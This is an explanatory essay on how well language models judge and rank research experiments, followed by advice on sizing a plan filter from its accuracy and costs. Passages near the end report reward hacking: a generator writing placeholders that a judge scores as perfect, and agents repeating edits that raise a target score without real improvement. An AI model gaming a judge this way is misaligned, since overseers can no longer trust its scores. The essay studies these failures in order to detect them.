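Researchers usually choose among their own ideas, and the ones they reject leave no record. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) avoided this problem by running every proposed experiment. It gave six models seven recent papers on language processing, along with their code. For each paper, each model proposed five small experiments to show whether a direction deserved a larger study. The model stated a hypothesis for each experiment and a measurable result that would count as success, then estimated the probability of that result. It also ranked the five experiments by how much each was worth pursuing.

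Each model did this twice per paper, once as a single agent and once as a team of copies that drafted and criticised one another's ideas. One model's provider refused its requests on one paper, which left 83 sets of five, or 415 experiments. Other agents then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, with up to 45 minutes per experiment on a single chip, and obtained results for 412. Three language models audited the results and ranked each set of five by research value.

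Proposing and running the experiments cost about $1,600, excluding the audits. That is far less than Si and colleagues paid people to carry out 43 ideas, but these experiments were much smaller. The typical one took an agent 12 minutes to implement.

Of the 415 experiments the models could choose from, 194 were sound, valuable and new, according to the audits and a literature search. In a further review, language models judged that 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of.

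In 38% of the sets, the experiment that the model ranked first was also the one that the auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment that the model had written down first did about as well. The top-ranked experiment led it by 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8 to 15. The models' rankings therefore predict something about how experiments will turn out, but they haven't been shown to work better than running whichever idea came first, which requires no ranking.

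The two methods give similar results partly because the models largely ranked their ideas in the order they had written them, putting the first one on top in 47% of the sets. They also tended to write the obvious ideas first. To identify obvious ideas, Kanke had all six models list follow-up experiments after reading only the original paper. The first experiment in a set was on one of these lists 61% of the time, compared with 35% for the fifth.

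The auditors also tended to favour obvious follow-ups, so some of the agreement between ranking and audit may come from a preference that the models share. The models' first choices were no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

Kanke scored the models' forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the result occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the result occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25.

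| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The success rate on the other six papers, used for every experiment | 0.240 |
| A fresh copy of the model that proposed the experiment | 0.198 |
| The model that proposed the experiment | 0.192 |
| The average of fresh copies of all six models | 0.179 |

The forecasts were somewhat informative. However, the model that had read the code, searched the literature and designed the experiment did not forecast measurably better than a fresh copy that saw only the original paper and short descriptions of the experiments. Averaging several models' forecasts may be an easy way to improve them, as it often is with people's forecasts.

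A high probability of success is also a poor reason to choose an experiment, because the model sets its own standard for success. Four of the sets included nearly the same experiment, which tested whether a model's own mistakes harm its later output more than random mistakes of the same size. Reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis, but the three proposals that required a difference of five percentage points succeeded and the one that required eight failed.

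OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol generally set stricter standards for success than Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Their sound experiments met those standards 25% of the time, compared with 52% for the two Claude models, but they proposed most of the experiments that were both original and non-obvious. A filter that selected for likely success would therefore favour easy standards and familiar ideas. It would also reject some informative experiments, because half of the sound experiments that missed their standard still gave clear evidence, mostly against the hypothesis.

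Claude Opus 5.5 took part in both this study and *TasteVal*, where it did better than the best experts. The two results are compatible. In *TasteVal*, a model chooses one experiment, sees the result and chooses again, so it can abandon a poor idea quickly. Kanke's models had to rank all five before seeing any results. Much of what looks like taste in a working researcher may be the ability to notice early that something isn't working, which a single ranking doesn't test.

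Kanke's study also lacks a human comparison. Language models supplied every label, and two of the three auditors were models that also proposed experiments. The auditors knew the results when they ranked the experiments, so they may have favored a lucky outcome over a well-chosen question. The proposing models knew that all five experiments would run, and they might have ranked them more carefully if the ranking had decided which ones to run.

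### Choosing the next direction

After finishing a project, researchers usually suggest what should come next. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tests whether models choose the same directions. A model reads a project's goal, the hypotheses tested and the main results, then chooses between two directions. One comes from the future work section or remarks in the project's paper, and the other comes from a similar paper.

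In one example, the project trained AI systems to answer questions by searching biomedical papers. One option for the next step was to give the systems tools that scientists use, such as one for following citations from paper to paper. The other was to let human experts approve or redirect the systems' decisions. The authors had suggested the tools, but either option would be reasonable.

Across 80 such pairs from 19 papers, eight models agreed with the authors on 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs under the both-orders rule. The models also chose the other direction in both orders on 15.0% to 36.2% of pairs, so many of their disagreements were stable preferences rather than guesses. On 24 pairs, at least half of the models chose the other direction in both orders. These models may share a bias, or may have noticed something the authors overlooked.

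In 64 of the 80 pairs, the authors' suggestion was closer in wording and subject to the rest of the project than the other option was. Always picking the more similar option requires no judgment, but it would have agreed with the authors 80% of the time, more often than any of the models did. A developer could therefore train a model to score 80% just by teaching it to stay close to what a project has already done.

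People didn't agree with the authors especially often either. In a small pilot, ten participants answered questions about 23 of the pairs and chose the authors' direction in 58 of 95 answers (61%). They saw each pair in only one order, so guessing would have scored 50%. Gemini 3 Pro, the model that agreed with the authors most, would have scored about 76% on the full set by the same measure, though the participants' pairs may have been harder.

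### Predicting what a field will work on

The test with the widest choice is *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had them write over 90,000 proposals. It then measured how closely the proposals resembled papers that researchers in the same areas published in 2026. Some agents received an assigned topic or an overview of the field, while others had to choose for themselves.

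To compare ideas, Zhong and colleagues had a language model break each proposal and paper down into its type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. The model then checked which of these each 2026 paper shared with the most similar proposals, and rarer matches counted for more. They also compared the 2026 papers with one another, because proposals couldn't be expected to predict the papers exactly. On average, the papers covered about 12% of one another's ideas by this measure. The agents' proposals covered roughly 2%, which is 18% of the human level. The literature they cited came closer, at about 26% of the human level.

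Both people and agents matched a paper's problem or motivation much more often than its approach. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models can identify roughly what a field works on but can't turn it into the right concrete methods. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash support this, but those for Meta's Llama 4 Scout don't, because it stayed at about a third of the human level on problems, approaches and plans alike. The six models were mostly small or inexpensive, so the results may not apply to the best models available.

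A proposal that matches no paper might be a good idea that everyone has missed. To find out, Zhong and colleagues asked eleven reviewers to rate 192 proposals and papers without telling them which were which. On a 100-point scale, the reviewers gave the proposals an average overall rating of 39 and the papers 49. Proposals that matched no paper averaged 38 overall, compared with 39 for those that did, but the reviewers rated their likelihood of success lower, at 47 compared with 54.

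Zhong and colleagues take this as evidence that the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities. They may be right, but nobody carried out the proposals, so the conclusion rests on the reviewers' forecasts. The reviewers also guessed that 86% of the proposals were machine-written, which could have lowered their ratings.

The ratings raise a problem for the benchmark. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models, but its proposals got the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and got the highest, 46.9. The review included only 16 proposals from each model, so the models' exact order is uncertain. Still, a laboratory that chose between these two by the number of human ideas they matched would have picked the one whose proposals the reviewers rated much lower.

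### What agreement can tell a laboratory

It matters whether a model agrees with researchers. Researchers know which parts of their project were harder than they look and which ideas they have already tried without success, and little of this gets into their paper. A model that keeps disagreeing with them has probably missed something. Baig and colleagues also argue that a model that predicts experts' preferences well could stand in for their feedback, which would save a lot of time even if the experts are sometimes wrong.

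But an author's suggestion shows only which direction the author liked, since nobody has pursued both directions and compared them. Remarks about future work are also an imperfect record of taste, because authors sometimes use them to answer an expected criticism or to mention work they don't intend to do themselves.

Judging proposals by their agreement with a whole field also favours crowded subjects, as judging them by citations does. A model that perfectly predicted next year's papers would propose only projects that somebody else was about to finish, and a good proposal on a neglected question would match none of those papers.

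A laboratory can reasonably compare a model's rankings with its staff's to find choices that need a second look. If the model ranks a plan last and the staff rank it first, someone should find out why. The reason may be a misread sentence or an earlier paper that the staff didn't know about, and they can check either without running an experiment. If the rankings differ simply because the model and the staff predict different results, only an experiment will show which prediction is right.

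### Would a good reviewer also choose well?

None of these tests compares the same model's skill at judging finished papers with its skill at choosing what to do next, so none measures transfer directly.

| Test | What the model chose | What counted as right | What anyone ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | One of two directions at a fork in a task | The direction with the better outcome | Both directions |
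| *TasteVal* | A series of experiments on a given problem | A high score for the computing time used | The experiments chosen |
| Baig and colleagues | One of two proposals | An expert's confident preference | Nothing |
| Kanke | Which of its own five experiments to rank first | The one that auditors valued most after seeing the results | All five, with a few failures |
| Trehan and Chopra | One of two directions for a project | The authors' own suggestion | Nothing |
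| Zhong and colleagues | What to propose in a research area | Resemblance to later papers | None of the proposals |

Two of the studies come close. In Kanke's study, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both ranked experiments before the results and audited them afterwards, but the audits helped set the labels, so they can't be scored against independent ones. Pan and colleagues had models judge forks with the full record, but kept only the questions on which those models agreed with the label, so the models' accuracy with hindsight is 100% by construction.

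Kanke has released the experiments with their forecasts and results, so a direct test would be fairly cheap. Human experts could rank each set of five from the finished results. Several models would then rank the same sets twice, first from the descriptions alone and later with the results, and each ranking would be scored on how closely it matched the experts'. If the skill carries over, the same models should do best both times. With 20 models, the test could reliably detect a correlation of about 0.6 between the two scores, while six would be enough to detect only a nearly perfect one.

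Newer and larger models tend to be better at most things, so even a strong correlation between skill at reviewing papers and skill at judging plans wouldn't show that training a model to review papers improves its choice of experiments. Testing that would require training one copy of a model on reviews, leaving another copy unchanged, and comparing how well the two choose among experiments that haven't been run yet. A laboratory could still use the correlation to choose between models, since the better reviewer would probably also be the better judge of plans.

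## Deciding how much a filter may discard

A filter costs a laboratory more than it saves if the good ideas it rejects are worth more than the cost of the experiments it avoids. To find out, the laboratory needs to know the filter's accuracy, how many ideas it would discard, the cost of an experiment and roughly what a good idea is worth.

### Counting what gets through

Suppose the group studying lost arithmetic has 20 plans, 4 of them good. Its filter passes 60% of the good plans and 40% of the bad ones. If we draw one good and one bad plan at random, the filter passes only the good one 36% of the time, and passes both or rejects both 48% of the time. Counting half of those ties as correct gives a pairwise accuracy of 60%. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested on research proposals also scored 60%.

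| | Good plans | Bad plans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Rejected | 1.6 | 9.6 | 11.2 |

On average, the share of good plans rises from 20% to 27%, and the group loses 1.6 of its 4 good plans. If each experiment costs $1,000, the filter saves $11,200. Whether that makes up for the lost plans depends on the value of a good one:

| Value of a good plan | Profit from running all 20 | Profit from running those that pass | Best choice |
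|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | −$8,000 | −$1,600 | Run none |
| $4,000 | −$4,000 | $800 | Use the filter |
| $6,000 | $4,000 | $5,600 | Use the filter |
| $10,000 | $20,000 | $15,200 | Run all 20 |

The last two rows differ because one in seven of the rejected plans is good. The group would have to run about seven rejects, at a cost of $7,000, to find one good plan, so the filter beats running everything only if a good plan is worth less than $7,000.

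A group that can't afford all 20 experiments faces an easier decision. If it has money for about nine, a random choice would include 1.8 good plans and the filter's choice would include 2.4. Losing good plans also matters less if the group can easily get more plans of the same quality. With 33 plans instead of 20, the filter would pass about 15, including 4 good ones, so the group would find as many good plans as it would by running the original 20, with five fewer experiments. But extra plans don't make up for a rejected plan that nobody would think of again.

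The group can also choose how strict to be. These three filters all have a pairwise accuracy of 60%:

| Filter | Good plans passed | Bad plans passed | Share of passed plans that are good | Rejects per good plan lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 3.6 of 4 | 11.2 of 16 | 24% | 13 |
| Medium | 2.4 of 4 | 6.4 of 16 | 27% | 7 |
| Strict | 1.2 of 4 | 1.6 of 16 | 43% | 6 |

The strict filter discards most of the good plans, even though its selection looks best. If a good plan is worth $10,000, the group earns $21,200 with the lenient filter, more than it would by running every plan. The more a good plan is worth compared with the cost of an experiment, the less the filter should discard.

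### From accuracy to expected gain

Many judges rank plans instead of passing or failing them, and a laboratory may run only the plan at the top. To estimate what it gains, we assume that merit and the judge's scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of r between them. If we draw two plans at random, the judge is right when the difference in score has the same sign as the difference in merit. The probability of that is the pairwise accuracy, p:

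p = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, so r = sin(π(p − 0.5))

The angles are in radians. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a correlation of 0.31, and 77% to 0.75.

A plan that scores one standard deviation above average has an expected merit r standard deviations above average. The expected gain from running the top-scored of n plans, compared with a random one, is therefore:

gain = r × (expected highest of n draws from a standard bell curve)

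| Plans to choose from | Expected highest draw | Gain at 60% accuracy | Gain at 77% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.48 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.77 | 1.88 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.00 | 2.43 |

The gains are in standard deviations of merit. If the arithmetic scores that the group's plans would preserve have a standard deviation of two points, choosing from ten plans gains about one point with a judge that is 60% accurate and 2.3 points with one that is 77% accurate. Choosing from ten plans with the more accurate judge gains more than choosing from 1,000 with the less accurate one, so improving the judge can help more than generating more ideas. The judge can improve only so far, because the correlation between its ratings and merit can't exceed the square root of the share of the variance in merit that is visible in the plan.

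Zheng and colleagues' results with machine-learning programs allow a rough check on the formula. In one test, their judge picked the better of two programs 61.3% of the time. For that accuracy, the formula implies an average rank correlation of about 0.28 in lists of five programs, and they measured 0.22. The formula seems to be a reasonable guide here, though its estimate is slightly high.

### Which accuracy to put in the formula

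The formula needs the judge's accuracy on random pairs of plans, including close ones. Many testers keep only pairs with a clear winner, which raises the measured accuracy. For example, a judge that is right on 60% of random pairs would be right on about 73% of pairs at least two standard deviations apart in merit, which make up only about a sixth of all pairs. Using 73% in the formula would give an expected gain of about 1.0 from ten plans, twice the real figure.

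The both-orders rule has the opposite effect. A judge that guesses afresh in each order scores 25% under this rule, and the formula would turn that score into a correlation of −0.71, as if the judge reliably preferred the worse plan. A tester should instead average over the two orders.

The 77% accuracy that Wen and colleagues measured has both problems, because they dropped ties and applied the both-orders rule. A laboratory shouldn't expect a gain of 1.15 from its own plans until it has tested the judge on them.

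### The highest score is usually too high

A plan can reach the top of a ranking because it is good or because the judge overrated it, and usually both are true. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which a score is the true merit plus an independent random error. If the errors average zero and both parts follow bell curves:

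expected merit = average merit + (score − average score) × (variance of merit)/(variance of merit + variance of error)

Suppose a judge predicts how many points each plan will gain. The true gains average zero with a standard deviation of 2, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 3. A plan with a high predicted gain will then achieve, on average, only 4/(4 + 9), or about 31%, of that gain.

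| Plans to choose from | Highest prediction | Expected true gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 points | 1.7 points | 3.8 points |
| 100 | 9.0 points | 2.8 points | 6.3 points |
| 1,000 | 11.7 points | 3.6 points | 8.1 points |

The top plan is still the best one to run, but a laboratory that budgets for the predicted gain will get less than it planned for, and the shortfall grows with the length of the list. The laboratory can easily detect this by comparing predictions with results for the plans it runs, and can then shrink future predictions by the right amount. Shrinking them doesn't change the ranking, but it may show that even the top plan isn't worth the cost.

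### Selecting too hard

In this simple case, choosing from a longer list always helps a little. Gao and colleagues found that with real reward models, lengthening the list can eventually make the choice worse. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the true scores and trained smaller reward models on its preference labels. A language model then wrote n answers to each request, a small reward model picked one, and the large model scored it. As n grew, that score first rose and then fell.

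They describe the curve with this formula:

true gain = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection has moved the chosen answers from what the language model normally writes, and the constants α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true gain is 0.83 for the best of 10 answers, peaks at 1.00 for the best of about 150, and drops to 0.66 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it still fit for up to 60,000.

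Their models are old, but the pattern matters for anyone who has a model write thousands of plans. A few of those plans may have some odd feature that the judge badly overrates, and the judge will pick those. To detect this, a laboratory can have the judge choose repeatedly from lists of 10 plans and lists of 100, then carry out the chosen plans. If the plans chosen from the longer lists score higher with the judge but do no better in experiments, longer lists aren't helping.

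With more training data, a judge can be used for stricter selection, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained newer reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a much larger model again standing in for the truth. They measured the highest true gain each model could reach when choosing among up to 8,192 answers. This peak rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which increases by only about 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

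Their theory also suggests that the number of candidates should grow at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. It doesn't give a safe number for any particular judge, and neither study tested research plans. But a laboratory with a few hundred past comparisons has good reason to be wary of letting a judge trained on them choose from thousands of plans.

### When the generator learns the judge's mistakes

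Training a generator on a judge's scores makes such mistakes more common, because the generator learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. For example, *Debate as Reward* (2026) trained a model to propose research ideas and used a language model to judge whether each idea matched the method in a real paper. The judge received the research question and the paper's abstract.

The generator learned to write placeholders where the idea should have been. The judge filled them in with an idea based on the abstract it had just read, then gave the proposal full marks because that idea matched the abstract very well. The developers tried more than 50 sets of instructions for the judge and eventually had several models discuss each proposal before scoring it.

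Anyone who read the winning proposals would have noticed the empty ones. A learned preference for fashionable terms or confident predictions is harder to spot, because the proposals still look like research. The warning sign is that the training judge's scores rise without a similar rise in experimental results.

### Similar ideas crowd out the rest

Even a perfectly accurate reward can narrow the range of ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, the researchers rewarded a model based on how well its ideas worked when another model ran them, without using a judge. One task was to train a small language model as well as possible in 25 minutes. After 68 rounds of training, the average reward had risen from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best idea in each round showed no clear improvement.

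The model had settled on two simple changes, replacing one standard component with another and averaging several saved versions of the model. These made up 51 of the 128 ideas in a round at the start and 119 by the end. Ideas whose code failed got no reward, so the model could raise its average reward by proposing changes that nearly always ran. That is sensible if every idea counts equally, but a laboratory usually cares most about its best result.

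*Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes a similar narrowing in automated research loops, where an agent keeps returning to edits that reliably raise its target score, sometimes without improving the underlying system.

A filter can narrow a list in the same way without any training. If a judge favors plans that mix in old examples, the top five may all be versions of that idea. The formula for the gain then overestimates it, because it assumes the plans are independent. In the worst case, ten plans are two ideas written five times each, and choosing among them gains no more than choosing between two. At 60% accuracy, the expected gain falls from 0.48 to 0.17.

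To check for this, a laboratory can count the distinct ideas before and after filtering. If that number falls much faster than the number of plans, the laboratory can limit how many versions of an idea may pass. Reserving some effort for new ideas also helps. The researchers who trained the model on experimental results tried a search that at first split each round evenly between variations on successful ideas and new ones. On a mathematical reasoning task, the search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best student's 68.8% in a university course that had set the same task. But two of the three models they used for the search stopped improving early.

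### Mistakes that nobody sees

A laboratory finds out that its filter passed a bad plan when it runs the experiment, but it doesn't find out that the filter rejected a good one, because nobody runs that plan. It could use a poor filter for years and be satisfied with it, because some of the plans the filter passes will succeed.

*HindSight* scored research ideas on their resemblance to influential later papers and had a language-model judge rate them. Among ideas that a model wrote with the help of a literature search, 23% scored high for resemblance but got a below-median rating from the judge, and only about 17% scored high on both. A filter that rejected the lower-rated half would have lost more of these promising ideas than it kept. The lost ideas tended to be specific and technical, without the exciting story that the judge favoured. A laboratory would never see this kind of loss in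 its own results. However, resembling a later paper isn't the same as succeeding in an experiment.

*Toward Auto-Research* (2026) describes a system that looks for research ideas by connecting published papers. Its developers argue that a wrongly passed idea wastes at most one experiment, while a wrongly rejected one may be lost for good, so they keep every rejected idea with its score. In one archive of 154 rejections, they found that lowering the pass mark from 0.30 to 0.20 would have let through about 30 more ideas, which people could inspect without running the judge again. Keeping rejected ideas makes mistakes recoverable but doesn't show which rejections were mistakes, and the developers hadn't yet measured how often their judge rejects good ideas.

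A filter can also lose good plans if it treats plans whose results are hard to predict like plans that are probably bad. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 497,000 past runs of machine-learning programs. The model uses a new program's code to predict whether the program will crash and what score it will get, and estimates how likely the prediction is to be right. An agent uses these predictions to choose among four candidate programs at each step.

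In one comparison, the agent averaged the 38.6th percentile on human leaderboards when it always chose the program with the best predicted score, and the 45.4th when it gave extra credit to programs with uncertain predictions. The advantage was smaller in the main 12-hour runs (52.1 versus 50.2) and could be due to chance. Still, the reasoning for the extra credit is sound, because a program with an uncertain prediction is more likely to be good than one confidently predicted to fail.

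Ko and colleagues also let the agent skip real runs when the model was confident, unless the program's predicted score was the best so far. This cut running time by 30% to 40% with little change in the results. In a separate test, skipping by confidence took 19% less running time than skipping at random and gave similar final results. These savings depend on the model having been trained on the tasks. It predicted the output correctly for 77.9% of new programs on tasks from its training, but for only 53.3% on three tasks outside it.

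### Improving ideas before choosing among them

A filter treats a plan's quality as fixed, but many plans have faults that someone could repair in an hour, such as a missing baseline or a dataset that doesn't exist. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* tests whether repairing plans is a better use of effort than ranking them. A small language model wrote 16 ideas for each of ten topics. The study compared several ways of turning these into a final set of 50, counting how many ideas in each set were both strong and distinct.

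| Method | Strong, distinct ideas | Total cost in tokens (pieces of text) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first ideas written | 0 | 60,700 |
| Rank the ideas and take the best | 0 | 77,400 |
| Refine every idea in the final set | 21.8 | 115,400 |
| Refine four random ideas per topic | 22.2 | 105,000 |
| Refine four varied, promising ideas per topic | 23.7 | 105,200 |

Ranking didn't help. The ranked ideas averaged 2.7, compared with 3.9 for the first ones written. Refining made a large difference, and it hardly mattered which ideas the system refined. Choosing varied ideas to refine added only 1.5 strong ideas over choosing at random.

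However, nobody tested these ideas in experiments, and the model that wrote them also scored them. The scoring rewarded plans that name their data, methods and measures, and refining adds those details. Four other models also rated the refined ideas higher, at 6.9 out of 9 on average compared with 5.3 for the unrefined ones, but they were given the same added detail. The results therefore show that refining produces more complete plans. Refining can probably prevent some wasted experiments, but it may also make a bad idea more persuasive, so a laboratory should compare refined plans with other refined plans.

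### A procedure for using a filter

1. Test the judge on the laboratory's own plans, including past failures, with the results hidden. Then convert its accuracy on random pairs into an expected gain.

2. Decide how strict to be from the costs. Estimate what share of the rejected plans would be good, and multiply it by the value of a good plan. If the answer is more than the cost of an experiment, the filter is discarding too much. When a good plan could be worth hundreds of experiments, even an accurate judge should reject only the plans it is nearly certain are bad.

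3. Compare the judge's choices with a random pick and with the first idea written, which did about as well as the models' own top choices when Kanke ran every proposal. At 60% accuracy, a laboratory choosing from ten plans each time would need about 70 projects from each method to reliably show that the judge beats a random pick. At 77%, about a dozen would be enough. If the laboratory can't run that many, it should treat the filter as unproven and keep it lenient.

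4. Run a random sample of the rejects. Choosing the most promising ones would not show how good the rest are. If none of 20 randomly chosen rejects turns out to be good, the true share could still be as high as 14%, or one in seven. That is just enough to justify discarding them when a good plan is worth seven experiments. The results will also be useful for training a better judge.

5. Use pilot runs where they are cheap. By the formula, the improvement in accuracy that Foster and colleagues got from five-minute pilots would increase the gain from ten plans from 0.74 to 1.20. The judge can then reject the hopeless plans and leave the pilots to decide among the rest.

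6. Test again whenever a model changes, including the one that writes the plans. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models had to tell more novel ideas from less novel ones. The more novel ideas always came from people. When models wrote the less novel ones, the judges did worse than when people had written them, and in some cases worse than chance. The results also differed according to which of five models had written the ideas. Giving a judge a literature search sometimes made it accept an unoriginal idea that it had correctly rejected without one, so a new search tool is also a reason to repeat the test.
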